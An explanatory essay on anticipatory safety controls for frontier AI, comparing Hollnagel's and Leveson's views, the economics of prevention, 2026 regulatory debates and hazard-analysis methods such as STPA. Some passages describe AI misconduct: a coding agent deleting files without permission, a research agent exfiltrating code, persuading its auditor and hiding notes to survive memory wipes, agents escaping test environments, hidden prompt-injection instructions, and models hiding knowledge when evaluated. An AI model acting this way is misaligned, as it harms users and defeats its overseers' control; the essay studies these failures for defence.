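# Anticipating and controlling failures of frontier AI systems before release

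## What is a safety control that acts before a failure?

In safety engineering, a control is any measure that prevents, detects or limits harm. An anticipatory control is one that a developer puts in place against a foreseen failure before that failure has caused harm. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Before a developer releases one to people outside the company, someone has to work out how it might fail and which controls to use. The alternative is to release the model and fix failures after people complain about them.

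Most of the vocabulary comes from older fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where writers disagree about what the terms mean. *A resilience glossary shaped by context* (Mentges, Halekotte and colleagues, 2023) uses 91 definitions to organize the terms of a single field, the protection of critical infrastructure. The terms are easier to define with a single example, so this section uses an invented one.

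Suppose a company is about to release a coding agent, a model that writes software by running commands on a customer's computer. Customers will ask it to fix bugs, tidy up projects and free disk space. About once in a million tasks, it deletes files without the customer's permission. The company does not know this because it has tested the agent on only 10,000 tasks. If those tasks resemble the customers' tasks, the test had a 99% chance of showing no such deletion. Once customers run a million tasks a day, the agent will delete someone's files without permission about once a day.

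A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions. Here, the hazard is that the agent is running with the ability to delete files outside its task, on a disk with no backup. Nothing has gone wrong yet, and on nearly every task nothing will. *Safety-III*, a paper on healthcare by MIT aeronautics professor Nancy Leveson, gives the example of a patient who receives the wrong drug. The patient may come to no harm, but the hospital still has to control the hazard because the wrong drug will harm patients in some cases.

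A failure is behaviour of the model or its controls that departs from what people intended, such as the agent issuing the delete command. An incident is a failure that causes harm or affects people or systems outside the model's permitted bounds. The deletion is therefore an incident even if the customer restores every file from a backup, because the agent acted outside its permissions. If a lock on the folder stops the command, or the command misspells the folder name and matches nothing, the failure is a near miss.

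Software engineers often use "failure" and "incident" more loosely. *Learning From Lessons Learned* (Sillito and Pope, 2024) uses them interchangeably for breakdowns serious enough that a system's owners publish a report. That usage suits a study of outages, but it would leave the company with very little to study, since near misses may be most of what it sees.

Accidents can also happen when every component does what its specification says, a point that *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) carries over from accident research to AI. For example, the agent might correctly clear out its own temporary folder, where another program, also working correctly, has just saved the customer's accounts. Nobody intended the result, so it counts as a failure of the system, but either program would pass if tested alone.

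### The stages of a model's life

A model can do harm well before its release. During training, the developer adjusts the model's internal numbers until its behaviour scores well. A coding agent's training includes practice on computers set aside for the purpose, and if one of these is badly isolated, the agent may be able to reach real files. Testing carries the same danger, but the model is more finished and staff deliberately give it awkward tasks.

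The next stage is internal use, in which the developer's employees work with the model, often before any customer does. This puts the company's own files at risk, and these may include the logs and test results it will use to make the release decision. A limited release gives access to a few chosen customers, which puts other people's property at risk, though the company can still contact every customer directly. After general release, the model is used so much that a one-in-a-million failure happens daily. If the company has also published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it cannot take them back.

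Kroll and colleagues mention a similar sequence, from data collection through training and evaluation to monitoring, but choose not to base their analysis on it. In their view, risk depends on the whole arrangement of people, incentives and machinery, however the stages are divided. This is a good reason not to treat each stage in isolation. The stages still matter for setting deadlines, because harm can occur months before release. If an agent deletes an employee's files during internal use, a backup system that goes live on release day comes too late to recover them.

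### Preventive, detective and corrective controls

A preventive control keeps the failure from happening. The company could leave the delete command out of the agent's tools. A detective control reveals a failure. A second model could read every command the agent issues and alert a person when one touches files outside the task. A corrective control limits or undoes the damage. The company could take a snapshot of the customer's disk before each task and restore deleted files from it.

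A control is anticipatory if people install it before the failure, whether it takes effect before, during or after the failure. A snapshot is used after data has been deleted, but it is anticipatory because somebody had to foresee the deletion and arrange for the copy. An airbag is anticipatory for the same reason.

Real controls are hard to sort under these headings. In a podcast episode, *What is the full story behind safety I and safety II*, David Provan and Drew Rae, safety researchers at Griffith University in Australia, try to sort the controls in a car. Good visibility helps the driver to drive well, a lane-departure warning detects drift, and seatbelts and airbags protect people in a crash. Provan starts placing these on a bow-tie diagram, which has one unwanted event at the knot, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, and finds that everything looks preventive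 in some way. How a control is classified depends largely on which event is placed at the knot. For example, a file permission that blocks any delete command outside the project folder is preventive if the event is the loss of the files, but if the event is the agent issuing the command, the block comes afterwards and limits the harm. Two teams can therefore report different numbers of preventive controls for identical software.

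Safety engineers prefer some kinds of control to others. Leveson's order is to eliminate the hazard if possible, otherwise make it rarer, and as a last resort provide a way to notice and reverse it before serious harm follows. In hospitals, for example, tubing connectors of different shapes make it impossible to attach a feeding tube to a drug line, whereas a written policy only makes the mistake less common. But elimination has drawbacks. Universal connectors are cheaper, and the coding agent would be poor at tidying projects if it couldn't delete anything. Leveson usually advises combining prevention with a means of reversal, which for the company might mean using both tight permissions and snapshots.

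Kroll and colleagues think that AI developers neglect the top of this ranking. The safeguards they find in use include training a model towards desired behaviour, red teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find known kinds of failure), filters that check for unsafe behaviour, and monitoring after deployment. They argue that many of these improve a component but leave responsibility for safety with front-line developers or customers. A pop-up asking the customer to approve every command would be a clear example. It looks like a control, but after dozens of pop-ups the customer clicks "yes" without reading.

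### Hollnagel's four abilities

Any set of controls will miss something, and customers will use the agent in ways its designers did not expect, so somebody has to keep revising the controls. Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher at the University of Southern Denmark, has described what an organisation must be able to do for that. His field, resilience engineering, studies how organisations keep working under unexpected conditions. His paper *How Resilient Is Your Organisation?* (2010) defines resilience as the ability to adjust before, during or after a disturbance so that required operations continue, and divides it into four abilities.

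Anticipating means dealing with what Hollnagel calls the potential, which covers developments beyond the range of current operations, such as new technology, new laws or a change in what customers want. He holds that this goes further than ordinary risk assessment and requires an explicit model of the organisation and its surroundings. Monitoring means dealing with the critical, which covers near-term changes that threaten current work. It needs leading indicators, signs that reliably come before an event, because a count of past accidents comes too late. Responding means dealing with the actual. The organisation must notice that something has happened, judge it important enough to act on, know how to act, and have the resources. Learning means dealing with the factual. Hollnagel holds that if behaviour has not changed, probably nobody has learned anything, even if the organisation has filled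 a database with accident statistics.

Hollnagel prescribes no fixed balance between responding, monitoring, learning and anticipating. A fire brigade, for example, depends more on responding than on anticipating. But Hollnagel (2010) says in a set of slides that an organisation lacking any one of the four is not resilient, however good it is at the others. By his account, every organisation puts some effort into responding, and many put some into learning, often in a stereotyped way. Fewer keep up monitoring through a long quiet period, and very few work seriously at anticipating.

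The abilities form a loop, and the coding agent shows how one leads to the next. Some weeks before release, the team notices that trial customers now give the agent the whole disk instead of a single folder. The team realises that a customer could ask for more free space and the agent could delete a folder of family photographs, mistaking it for leftovers from an old project. Anticipating this failure helps the team decide what to monitor. Lost photographs would be a lagging indicator. A leading one might be the number of times the file permissions block a delete command, if the team checks that blocked commands go up before deletions do. Hollnagel warns that people who do not understand how their organisation works pick their indicators by association.

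One night the count of refusals jumps. The team's ability to respond now depends on what it arranged weeks earlier: whether someone is on duty to see the alert, whether that person has the authority to pause the agent for every customer, and whether the snapshots exist. Afterwards the team finds that an update had changed how the agent reads folder names. If it corrects the update and adds such folders to the test set, it has learned in Hollnagel's sense. It can then use its better understanding of how deletions happen to anticipate failures again.

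Learning from failures is difficult when they are rare. Hollnagel says that learning requires frequent opportunities, similar events, and some way to confirm the lesson, and he concedes that rare events meet these conditions badly. Even when experience is plentiful, its lessons can go unused. Sillito and Pope reviewed 13 incident reports from companies such as GitHub, Cloudflare and Slack and found 50 stated lessons, of which 29 came with at least one planned action. The companies may have recorded actions for the other 21 elsewhere. Hollnagel recommends also studying what goes right, including near misses, because it happens much more often.

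### Leveson's objection

*From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015) contrasts two approaches to safety. Safety-I, the traditional approach, defines safety as a state in which as few things as possible go wrong, and its method is "find and fix". Safety-II aims for as many things as possible to go right. The paper argues that if a procedure fails once in 10,000 times, Safety-I examines the one failure and ignores the 9,999 successes, which happened because people adjusted to circumstances.

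Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, replied that Safety-I is a straw man, unlike anything she had seen in 40 years of practice. She knew no engineer who believed that designers can foresee everything, and noted that engineers commonly call what they can't foresee "unknown unknowns". She argued that Hollnagel had overlooked the systems approach to safety, which aerospace and defence had used since the 1950s, and had confused product safety with workplace safety. She called Safety-II "a giant step backward". In the healthcare paper, Leveson writes that anticipating hazards has been standard practice for at least a century and that the Safety-II literature offers no method for doing it. Leveson and Hollnagel are both named on a 2006 book that the 2015 white paper cites for the origins of resilience engineering.

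Leveson has the better case on the history. Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, observes that Safety-I is Hollnagel's own construct and that hardly anyone outside his camp uses the label. But the white paper's position is milder than the one she attacks, because its account of Safety-I includes identifying hazards in advance to eliminate or contain them.

Leveson also shows that successes and failures can increase together, as when a chemical plant raises both its output and its pollution. This refutes Hollnagel's 2010 argument that a thing cannot go right and wrong at once, so more successes must mean fewer failures. The coding agent could likewise finish more tasks and delete more files every month. A long run without losses also misleads people, because it makes them confident while the risk stays the same. The mistake Leveson describes is counting successful tasks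 as evidence of safety. Studying those tasks is still useful if the team looks in them for the hazard, for example tasks in which the agent opened the wrong folder and happened not to delete it.

Hollnagel's side has mostly answered by claiming less. The white paper, published five years before the attack, had already called for combining the two outlooks. *Safety II professionals*, by Provan, Woods and colleagues, recasts the contrast as one between two ways of managing, centralized control and "guided adaptability", and drops the charge that engineers are naive. The best defence comes from Provan and Rae, who are otherwise hard on Hollnagel's book. Rae says its two definitions of safety are the same and distrusts its appeals to complexity. But Rae also says that foresight will always have gaps and that controls against specific dangers do nothing about a danger nobody listed, so an organisation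 also needs something that does not depend on correct predictions.

How much weight that deserves depends on how predictable the system is. The post *safe by design* (2020), on the software engineering blog Surfing Complexity, finds the two views complementary in their softer forms. It traces the remaining disagreement to Leveson's claim that engineers know the design of an engineered system and can usually predict the behaviour that emerges from it. That claim is reasonable for aircraft wiring but fits a frontier model badly, because developers choose the data and the training method but do not write the resulting behaviour. Nobody at the invented company could predict the deletions from the agent's internal numbers. Leveson's ranking does apply in full to the permissions, the snapshots and the alert that wakes somebody at night, because people designed them.

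## When is prevention better than repair after release?

Every control on the hypothetical coding agent has a drawback. Snapshots take up disk space, for example, and another month of testing makes customers wait another month for the agent. The company could skip most of these controls, release the agent and repair what breaks. Many software companies work roughly this way, and it is probably the right policy for a photo-editing app.

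### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a classic argument for repair in *Searching for Safety* (1988). The book opens with two approaches to risk, "trial and error, and trial without error" (quoted in the essay *Carrying the Fire*). The first lets people try something and correct their mistakes, while the second forbids trying it until someone has shown that it will do no harm. Wildavsky calls the attempt to predict and prevent dangers "anticipation" and describes it as control by a central mind. He prefers "resilience", which means learning from errors how to recover in better shape. Wildavsky treats the two as rivals, whereas Hollnagel counts anticipating as one part of resilience.

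Wildavsky thought that people learn what is dangerous mostly by doing things, so fewer trials leave more errors uncorrected. According to a profile of him on the website Contemporary Thinkers, he observed that most improvements in medicine, public health and manufacturing came from trial and error. A rule that requires today's "safest" practice stops the search for a safer one. Bans can also increase risk, because manufacturers who can no longer use a chemical with a slight but well-known toxicity may switch to a substitute that people know much less about. Similarly, a company that holds back a new AI model leaves its customers with the old one, which may wrongly delete more files.

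Wildavsky also counted wealth as a form of safety, because richer people eat better, live in safer places and see doctors more often. An expensive safety rule makes people poorer, so it can cause deaths as well as prevent them. According to *Risks in the Modern World*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, he wanted every such rule to prevent more deaths than it causes. The test is fair but hard to apply, because nobody can identify the people who die from being slightly poorer.

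In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. Within days, in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist*, Wildavsky (1979) considered whether the accident refuted his thesis that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All". He thought it did not, since accidents only confirm that risk is part of life. But the accident also shows that trial and error depends on precautions taken in advance. Engineers could study the error because the containment building, built years earlier to guard against a failure that had not yet happened, kept in most of the radioactive material. Snapshots similarly limit the damage from the coding agent's mistakes, so that people can learn from them.

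### Where trial and error breaks down

Wildavsky agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote that most decisions are reactions to what has already happened. They made an exception for conditions so precarious that a slight error could spread through the whole system and cause a catastrophe. People in those conditions would have to anticipate the difficulties "from which we could not recover".

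Prevention is most clearly better than repair when the harm is irreversible. A company can restore a deleted folder from a snapshot, but it can't undo the disclosure if its AI agent sends a customer's medical records to a stranger.

Prevention also matters more when an agent works quickly, because failures accumulate until somebody notices and acts. At a million tasks a day, an agent completes about 42,000 an hour. If a bad update spoils every task and the night staff take an hour to pause the agent, they have about 42,000 tasks to put right.

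Some errors also go unnoticed. A customer will notice missing photographs, but not a subtle new security hole in a program until someone breaks in, perhaps long after the company has discarded the snapshot. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights heard that AI can do harm very quickly and at a huge scale, that people often do not know a system is affecting them, and that the reasons for its results are unclear (*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, 2026).

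### What prevention is worth

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of causing $1 billion of harm after release, and a $5 million control would cut that chance to 1%. The control's expected saving is the reduction in probability, times the harm, times the share of the harm that repair cannot undo.

| Share of harm that repair can undo | Harm left after repair | Expected saving from prevention | Saving minus the $5 million cost |
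|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $100 million | $1 million | −$4 million |
| 50% | $500 million | $5 million | 0 |
| None | $1 billion | $10 million | +$5 million |

If repair can undo 90% of the harm, the company should keep its money and get good at repair. If nothing can be undone, prevention is worth twice its price. The two policies break even when repair can undo half. (The sum treats repair as free. If repair is expensive, prevention does better than the table shows.)

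The assumed 2% chance of harm is the least reliable number here. In *AI safety*, a briefing for members of the UK Parliament, Rough (2026) notes continuing disagreement about what risks AI poses and how likely they are. If the true chance is 0.2%, halving it saves $1 million, and the control is not worth its cost even if the harm is permanent. Two people who agree about reversibility can therefore still disagree about the control because one of them thinks the harm is ten times less likely.

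Expected cost is also a limited guide. A 1% chance of losing $1 billion has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $10 million. A company that makes many such bets and can pay for the bad ones can reasonably treat the two as equal, because its results average out. That reasoning fails for a loss that nobody would survive, which Wildavsky and Weiner treat as a separate case.

False alarms can make prevention cost more than it saves. Suppose the $5 million control is a test that catches half of the dangerous models but also flags one safe model in ten. Of 1,000 candidate models, 20 would cause the harm and 980 would not. The test holds back 10 of the dangerous models and 98 of the safe ones, so about nine in ten holds are mistakes. If each hold costs $50 million in lost use while staff investigate, the holds add $5.4 million per candidate. Prevention then costs $10.4 million to save $10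 million, so it is no longer worth it, even though the harm is permanent. If each hold costs $20 million, the total falls to about $7.2 million and the test is worth it again. A developer can therefore make prevention worthwhile by making the test more accurate or investigating holds faster.

Delaying a release can also harm people outside the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei, who runs the frontier AI developer Anthropic, expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is even partly right, some people who would otherwise have lived will die during any long delay.

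*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, gives figures based on OECD estimates for how much AI could add to the UK economy. At the top of the range, AI could add £38 billion a year to output and make the economy £400 billion larger after ten years. The low end would be nearer £12 billion a year. These figures cover the use of AI in general. If one new model were held back for a month, businesses would keep using the models they have, so the loss would be less than a twelfth of the annual gain.

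### Hosted models and downloadable weights

A hosted model runs on the developer's computers, and customers reach it over the internet. The developer can add a filter in an afternoon, go back to an earlier version or withdraw the model, so for many failures a hosted model belongs near the top row of the table. Downloadable weights belong near the bottom because, once people have copied them, the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

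The Commons committee lists insufficient safeguards for irreversible release among ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. It says that open-weight models are easy to adopt and hard to control once released, and that Chinese developers, who are beyond the reach of UK law, are producing more and more of them.

A developer can withdraw a hosted model, but this doesn't undo harm the model has already caused. If an attacker has used it to steal passwords, for example, withdrawing it prevents further thefts but doesn't reverse earlier ones. Withdrawal also depends on the developer keeping the model's weights secure. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development*, a think tank article, notes that thieves may copy a model's weights or a developer may release them by accident, and cites the unintended release of Meta's LLaMA.

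Making a model's weights downloadable weakens prevention as well as repair. The same article reports that researchers bypassed models' safeguards by training them on a few more examples, which could cost as little as $200. Refusal training may still protect an ordinary user of such a model from an accident, but it does little against someone who wants to do harm and can pay for that extra training, so the cut from 2% to 1% may never happen. The developer is then left with earlier controls, such as training the model without the dangerous ability or keeping the weights private.

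The think tank concludes that governments should step in before anyone develops the riskiest systems, because testing misses dangers that appear only in use. This conclusion is harder to accept than its account of the problem. If testers with a finished model cannot tell what it will do, officials who must decide before it exists will know even less, and Wildavsky would have expected them to ban some of the wrong systems.

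### The dispute over delay in 2026

Legislators face the same choice about laws as developers face about models. *Trust but Verify* (Scott Singer and colleagues, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2026) calls this choice an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so fast that an early law may entrench a policy that doesn't work, while a late one may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Singer and colleagues see SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, as a partial solution. It lets companies design their own methods of managing risk but makes them disclose the evidence, and it gives public bodies the means to check their claims. The state can then use what it learns to write better rules. This trial-and-error approach to legislation should work well for dangers that give some warning. The report mentions models that have found and exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside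 databases, and regulators can learn a good deal from such incidents. The approach is weaker against a permanent harm that no smaller harms precede. Singer and colleagues do not present SB 53 as sufficient, and they want California to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but it depends on the companies' cooperation and has no right to see a model before release. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee recommends a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. The gaps it lists include the lack of safety evidence before release and the lack of any power to halt deployment. The committee also argues that safety does not hold back growth, because people will not adopt AI they distrust. It says trust has already been damaged by agents that broke out of test environments and accessed government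 systems.

A House of Lords committee had feared the opposite in February 2024, when Tech Monitor reported its warning that a narrow focus on safety could leave the UK behind. The warning surprised observers who thought the government rather hands-off. A duty to prevent harm could have that effect if it obliged developers to pay for prevention at any cost, including in the top row of the table. Much depends on what counts as acceptable harm, and the lack of any definition is the first gap on the Commons committee's list.

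In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants developers to slow down so that work on safety can keep up. He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He argues that careful training, testing and safeguards can make the risk of disaster very small, so it is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. In the terms of the example, he thinks the $5 million can cut the 2% by much more than half.

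Amodei's essay outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter on the AI business, explains that the government could block a training run as well as a release. Amodei prefers to set the pace with capability thresholds rather than limits on computing power, because a company can then move faster by making its model safer. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones. Two weeks may be enough to catch a conspicuous fault before it affects the next model, but not a fault that takes months to appear.

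Some critics think this is not enough. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that good practice and moderate caution will be enough. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's own standard "woefully inadequate" and objects that a company that races ahead to set an example also makes its rivals race.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, thinks the alarm about AI is the problem. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he leaves safety to the developers and says that the fear of AI is "becoming a panic". He also asks why companies that want to slow down need the government's permission (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*), and he alleges regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to serve itself (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political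 ploy for major players*).

Sacks is right that companies can slow down on their own. Anthropic has its 14 days, and Parekh notes that OpenAI disclosed that it paused training of its most capable models in September. But a developer does not pay for all the harm its model does. Suppose it would bear only a tenth of the $1 billion. Prevention then costs the developer $5 million and saves it only $1 million, so it has no financial reason to act, even when nobody can undo the harm. A rival that skips the control also gets to market sooner.

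Making developers pay for the harm they cause would narrow that gap, provided they have the money. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the businesses that use their models, even though those businesses are often worse placed to prevent harm. Amodei wants both liability and regulation, and would not let a company escape a lawsuit by showing it had complied with the rules. Mowshowitz agrees with him on this.

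Some evidence supports the charge of regulatory capture. A draft bill leaked from Anthropic would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it not clearly better than passing nothing. In his November essay, Amodei argues instead that a federal law should mostly set a minimum and that states should be free to go further. Some supporters of regulation are suspicious too. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but also warns against leaving the job to Anthropic and OpenAI.

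A control that costs $5 million is a minor expense for either company but could put a start-up out of business. Rules that apply only above a high threshold of capability would spare most small firms, but they would still burden a newcomer just as it became a serious competitor. Anthropic may welcome that effect, which is a good reason for someone else to set the threshold, although Anthropic's motives do not change how likely or severe a permanent harm would be.

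## How can developers find failures that have not yet happened?

A company can weigh the cost of a control only after someone has thought of the failure it guards against. Past cases help little with a new product. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that most reports in public databases of AI incidents are voluntary. The databases may therefore contain the events that drew the most attention instead of the most likely or the worst, and they cannot contain events that have never occurred.

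Safety engineers look for failures before they happen by starting from the harm. They list the outcomes a company wants to avoid, such as destroying or leaking a customer's files, then work backwards to the ways the system could cause each one. Frontier AI developers have tended to do this informally. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that their published safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method.

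### STPA on the coding agent

Engineers in aviation, the car industry and defence use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that treats safety as a matter of control. In this view, accidents happen when a person or machine that should keep the system within safe limits gives the wrong command or gives none, often because of a mistaken belief about what is going on. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the analysis into four steps, which the invented coding agent can illustrate.

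Developers first name the losses and hazards. A loss is any outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable, in this case the destruction of a customer's files. The hazard is that the agent can delete files outside its task on a disk with no backup. Developers then restate the hazard as a constraint that the agent must never run with access to files that have no backup. A second constraint is that if the agent does run with such access, something must detect it and stop the agent before it deletes anything.

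The second step is to draw a diagram of who controls what and what feedback each controller gets. The duty engineer is at the top of the company's diagram, and can pause the agent and see a count of blocked delete commands. The agent is below the engineer. It sends commands to the customer's disk and gets back lists of folders and the results of its commands. A snapshot program copies the same disk before each task and gets back a message that the copy is complete. Every controller, human or machine, has what engineers call a process model, which is its beliefs about the thing it controls. The agent's process model is wrong if the agent mistakes a folder of photographs for leftovers from an old project.

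In the third step, the analyst checks each command in the diagram for four kinds of unsafe control action. It can be dangerous for the controller to withhold the command, to give it, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to continue it for too long or stop it too soon.

| Command | Not given | Given | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes files | It leaves temporary files in place, the disk fills up and the next snapshot fails | Asked to free space, it deletes the snapshots | It deletes a folder before the snapshot is complete | Does not apply to a single command |
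| Program takes a snapshot | It skips an external drive | It replaces the last good snapshot with a copy of a damaged disk | It starts after the agent's first command | It stops before it reaches the photographs |
| Engineer pauses the agent | The engineer ignores a jump in blocked commands | The pause also stops the snapshot program, which stays off when the agent restarts | The pause comes an hour late | The engineer lifts the pause before anyone has corrected the faulty update |

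Some unsafe commands are easy to overlook. An agent that deletes snapshots to free space is doing what the customer asked, and nothing has broken, but the company has lost a control it was counting on. Analysts using STPA assume the worst case throughout, so they record an unsafe command even if another safeguard would probably catch it.

The fourth step is to work out how each unsafe command could come about. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a formal structure for this, partly so that a reviewer can look for gaps. The structure has four questions, and for the late pause they might produce the following answers:

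- **The engineer has correct information but still acts too late.** Company rules require a manager's approval, and the manager is asleep.
- **The engineer's information is late or wrong.** The alert system sends its warnings in hourly batches.
- **The engineer gives the command, but it does not get through.** It reaches one data centre out of three.
- **The command gets through, but the agent does not respond as expected.** It finishes its current task before it stops.

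Each answer calls for a different control. The company could let the engineer act alone, send alerts immediately, rehearse a pause across all three data centres and make the agent stop in the middle of a task. A team whose only plan was to "improve shutdown" might have fixed one of these problems and missed the rest.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to a hypothetical coding agent, reconstructed from public documents, that a typical frontier developer might use internally. It lists six losses and eight hazards. One of the unsafe control actions it identifies is a kill command that the safety team sends after the agent has already produced something harmful. This is a realistic worry because, in the public accounts that give a figure, human review comes about 30 minutes after an interaction ends, and the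 hypothetical agent could finish about 21,000 tasks in that time.

### How well tested is STPA?

Mylius applied STPA to a safety case sketch published by other researchers. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The sketch concerned an AI company whose own research agent might try to secretly send the company's code to outsiders. The company wipes the agent's memory between tasks, has a weaker but trusted model check the agent's work, sends suspicious work to a human auditor and can shut everything down. Mylius started from 18 hazards, focused on the agent sending sensitive data outside the company, and followed up four unsafe control actions as examples.

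All four led to plausible weaknesses. Security staff might notice a theft in progress but delay the shutdown because they lack the authority to overrule the research managers. A bug might leave the memory wipe incomplete, with nobody checking that it worked. The agent might persuade the human auditor to approve bad work. It might also keep notes for itself in small changes to ordinary files, which would survive the wipe. Testing the model alone could hardly have revealed the first two.

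Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss. The caution is warranted because the study made no direct comparison, such as having a second team brainstorm about the same system. The safety case was a sketch that did not claim to be exhaustive, so gaps in it are weak evidence against unstructured methods in general. Mylius also accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes, and recommends a pilot study in which one or two people at an AI company would apply STPA to a single threat, compare the results with the company's existing list and track the cost.

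Some evidence for STPA comes from outside frontier AI. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in its services. Google judged, in hindsight, that finding these defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many others, at lower cost. They add that in some cases only STPA found the cause of an accident that the analysts had not heard about, which is a good test because the analysts could not work back from the answer. But Leveson and Thomas are the method's leading advocates, and they give no figures with the claim.

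### Failure modes, threat models and red teams

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is an older method that starts from the parts of a system. The analyst asks how each part could fail, what would cause the failure and what would follow. For the snapshot program, this would quickly identify a full disk, a lost connection and a corrupted copy as possible failures. FMEA works well for parts that fail in familiar ways.

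Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) tends to miss accidents in which every part works. Leveson and Thomas give the example of the Mars Polar Lander. Its landing legs produced a false touchdown signal when they unfolded, as engineers would have expected. The software, which had to shut down the engines at touchdown, took the signal for a landing and cut them 40 metres up. Slides from INCOSE, an association of systems engineers, show scenarios that involve failures and unsafe scenarios as two overlapping circles. FMEA covers the failures, including those that endanger nobody, while system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) covers the unsafe scenarios, even when nothing fails. Carlucci and colleagues set FMEA aside for this reason, because many of the dangers they cared about come from the way people, agents and monitors interact.

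Threat modelling starts from an adversary or a dangerous ability. Ziosi and colleagues warn that the term has two meanings. In cybersecurity, it means looking at a system as an attacker would, to find valuable assets and ways in. For example, an attacker could hide an instruction in a project file that makes a coding agent wipe the disk. In frontier AI, it sometimes means working out how a model could harm society, for example by helping criminals write malware. Either kind can miss an agent that deletes family photographs by mistake, because the accident needs neither an attacker nor an unusual ability. Ziosi and colleagues also find that many developers' frameworks concentrate on what models can do and are less systematic about the tools and settings in which people use them.

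These three methods can all begin on paper, but red-teaming needs a model to attack. Testers often look only for known kinds of failure, but *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends an open-ended version in which testers can look outside preset categories. Its example of what they might find is the ability to read very long documents. A model with this ability could help with biological weapons by drawing on papers that a user gives it. An analyst who had assumed that the model could use only what it learned in training would then have to revise the whole assessment.

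Open-ended red-teaming can reveal failures that nobody expected, which a diagram drawn in advance rarely does, but it is weak at finding rare ones. A team will probably miss a one-in-a-million deletion unless it guesses which tasks make deletion more likely. If it tests only the model, it will also miss failures outside the model, such as a manager being asleep. Not every developer has committed to this kind of search. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 0% for it because the framework described no procedure for finding new kinds of risk before deployment.

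STPA has trouble identifying gradual deterioration, so Carlucci and colleagues used Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method for this. It examines how ordinary variation in people's work can add up to an accident even when the controls work as designed. They identified three possible problems. A new model may replace an old one overnight while the monitors remain tuned to the old one. Exceptions to the permission rules may accumulate. Reviewers who read the agent's explanation alongside its code may confirm the explanation instead of checking the code. The method calls for observing people at work, but Carlucci and colleagues worked from documents, so they could not tell whether any of this was happening.

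### Predicting loss of control from behaviour

Hazard analysis produces failure scenarios but does not show which of two models is more likely to fail in those ways. Developers can investigate this by measuring precursor behaviours, smaller actions by a model that may come before a serious failure. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this for loss of control, which they define as a situation in which an AI system operates outside effective human control and regaining control would be very hard or impossible.

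They reasoned, from theories of crime and human behaviour, that serious misconduct needs a motive, an ability and weak oversight, and they divided these into 13 measurable aspects:

- **Misaligned motive:** curiosity beyond the assigned task, self-preservation, power-seeking, favouring AI over humans, and sycophancy (seeking approval at the expense of truth or safety).
- **Harm-enabling capability:** working autonomously, carrying out cyberattacks, and knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
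- **Monitoring evasion:** awareness of its situation, hiding its abilities, deception, persuasion and sabotage.

The team measured these with 29 tasks. To see whether a model hides dangerous knowledge, for example, they asked it the same questions twice, once with a prompt saying that it was under evaluation and once with a prompt saying that nobody was monitoring it. A drop in accuracy under evaluation counted as hiding. They averaged the results into three scores between 0 and 1, for motive (M), capability (C) and evasion (E), and multiplied them:

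Loss-of-control score = M × C × E

A model with 0.4 for motive, 0.6 for capability and 0.5 for evasion has an overall score of 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.12. If its evasion were only 0.1, the overall score would fall to 0.024. Multiplying reflects the assumption that a model is dangerous only when all three are present.

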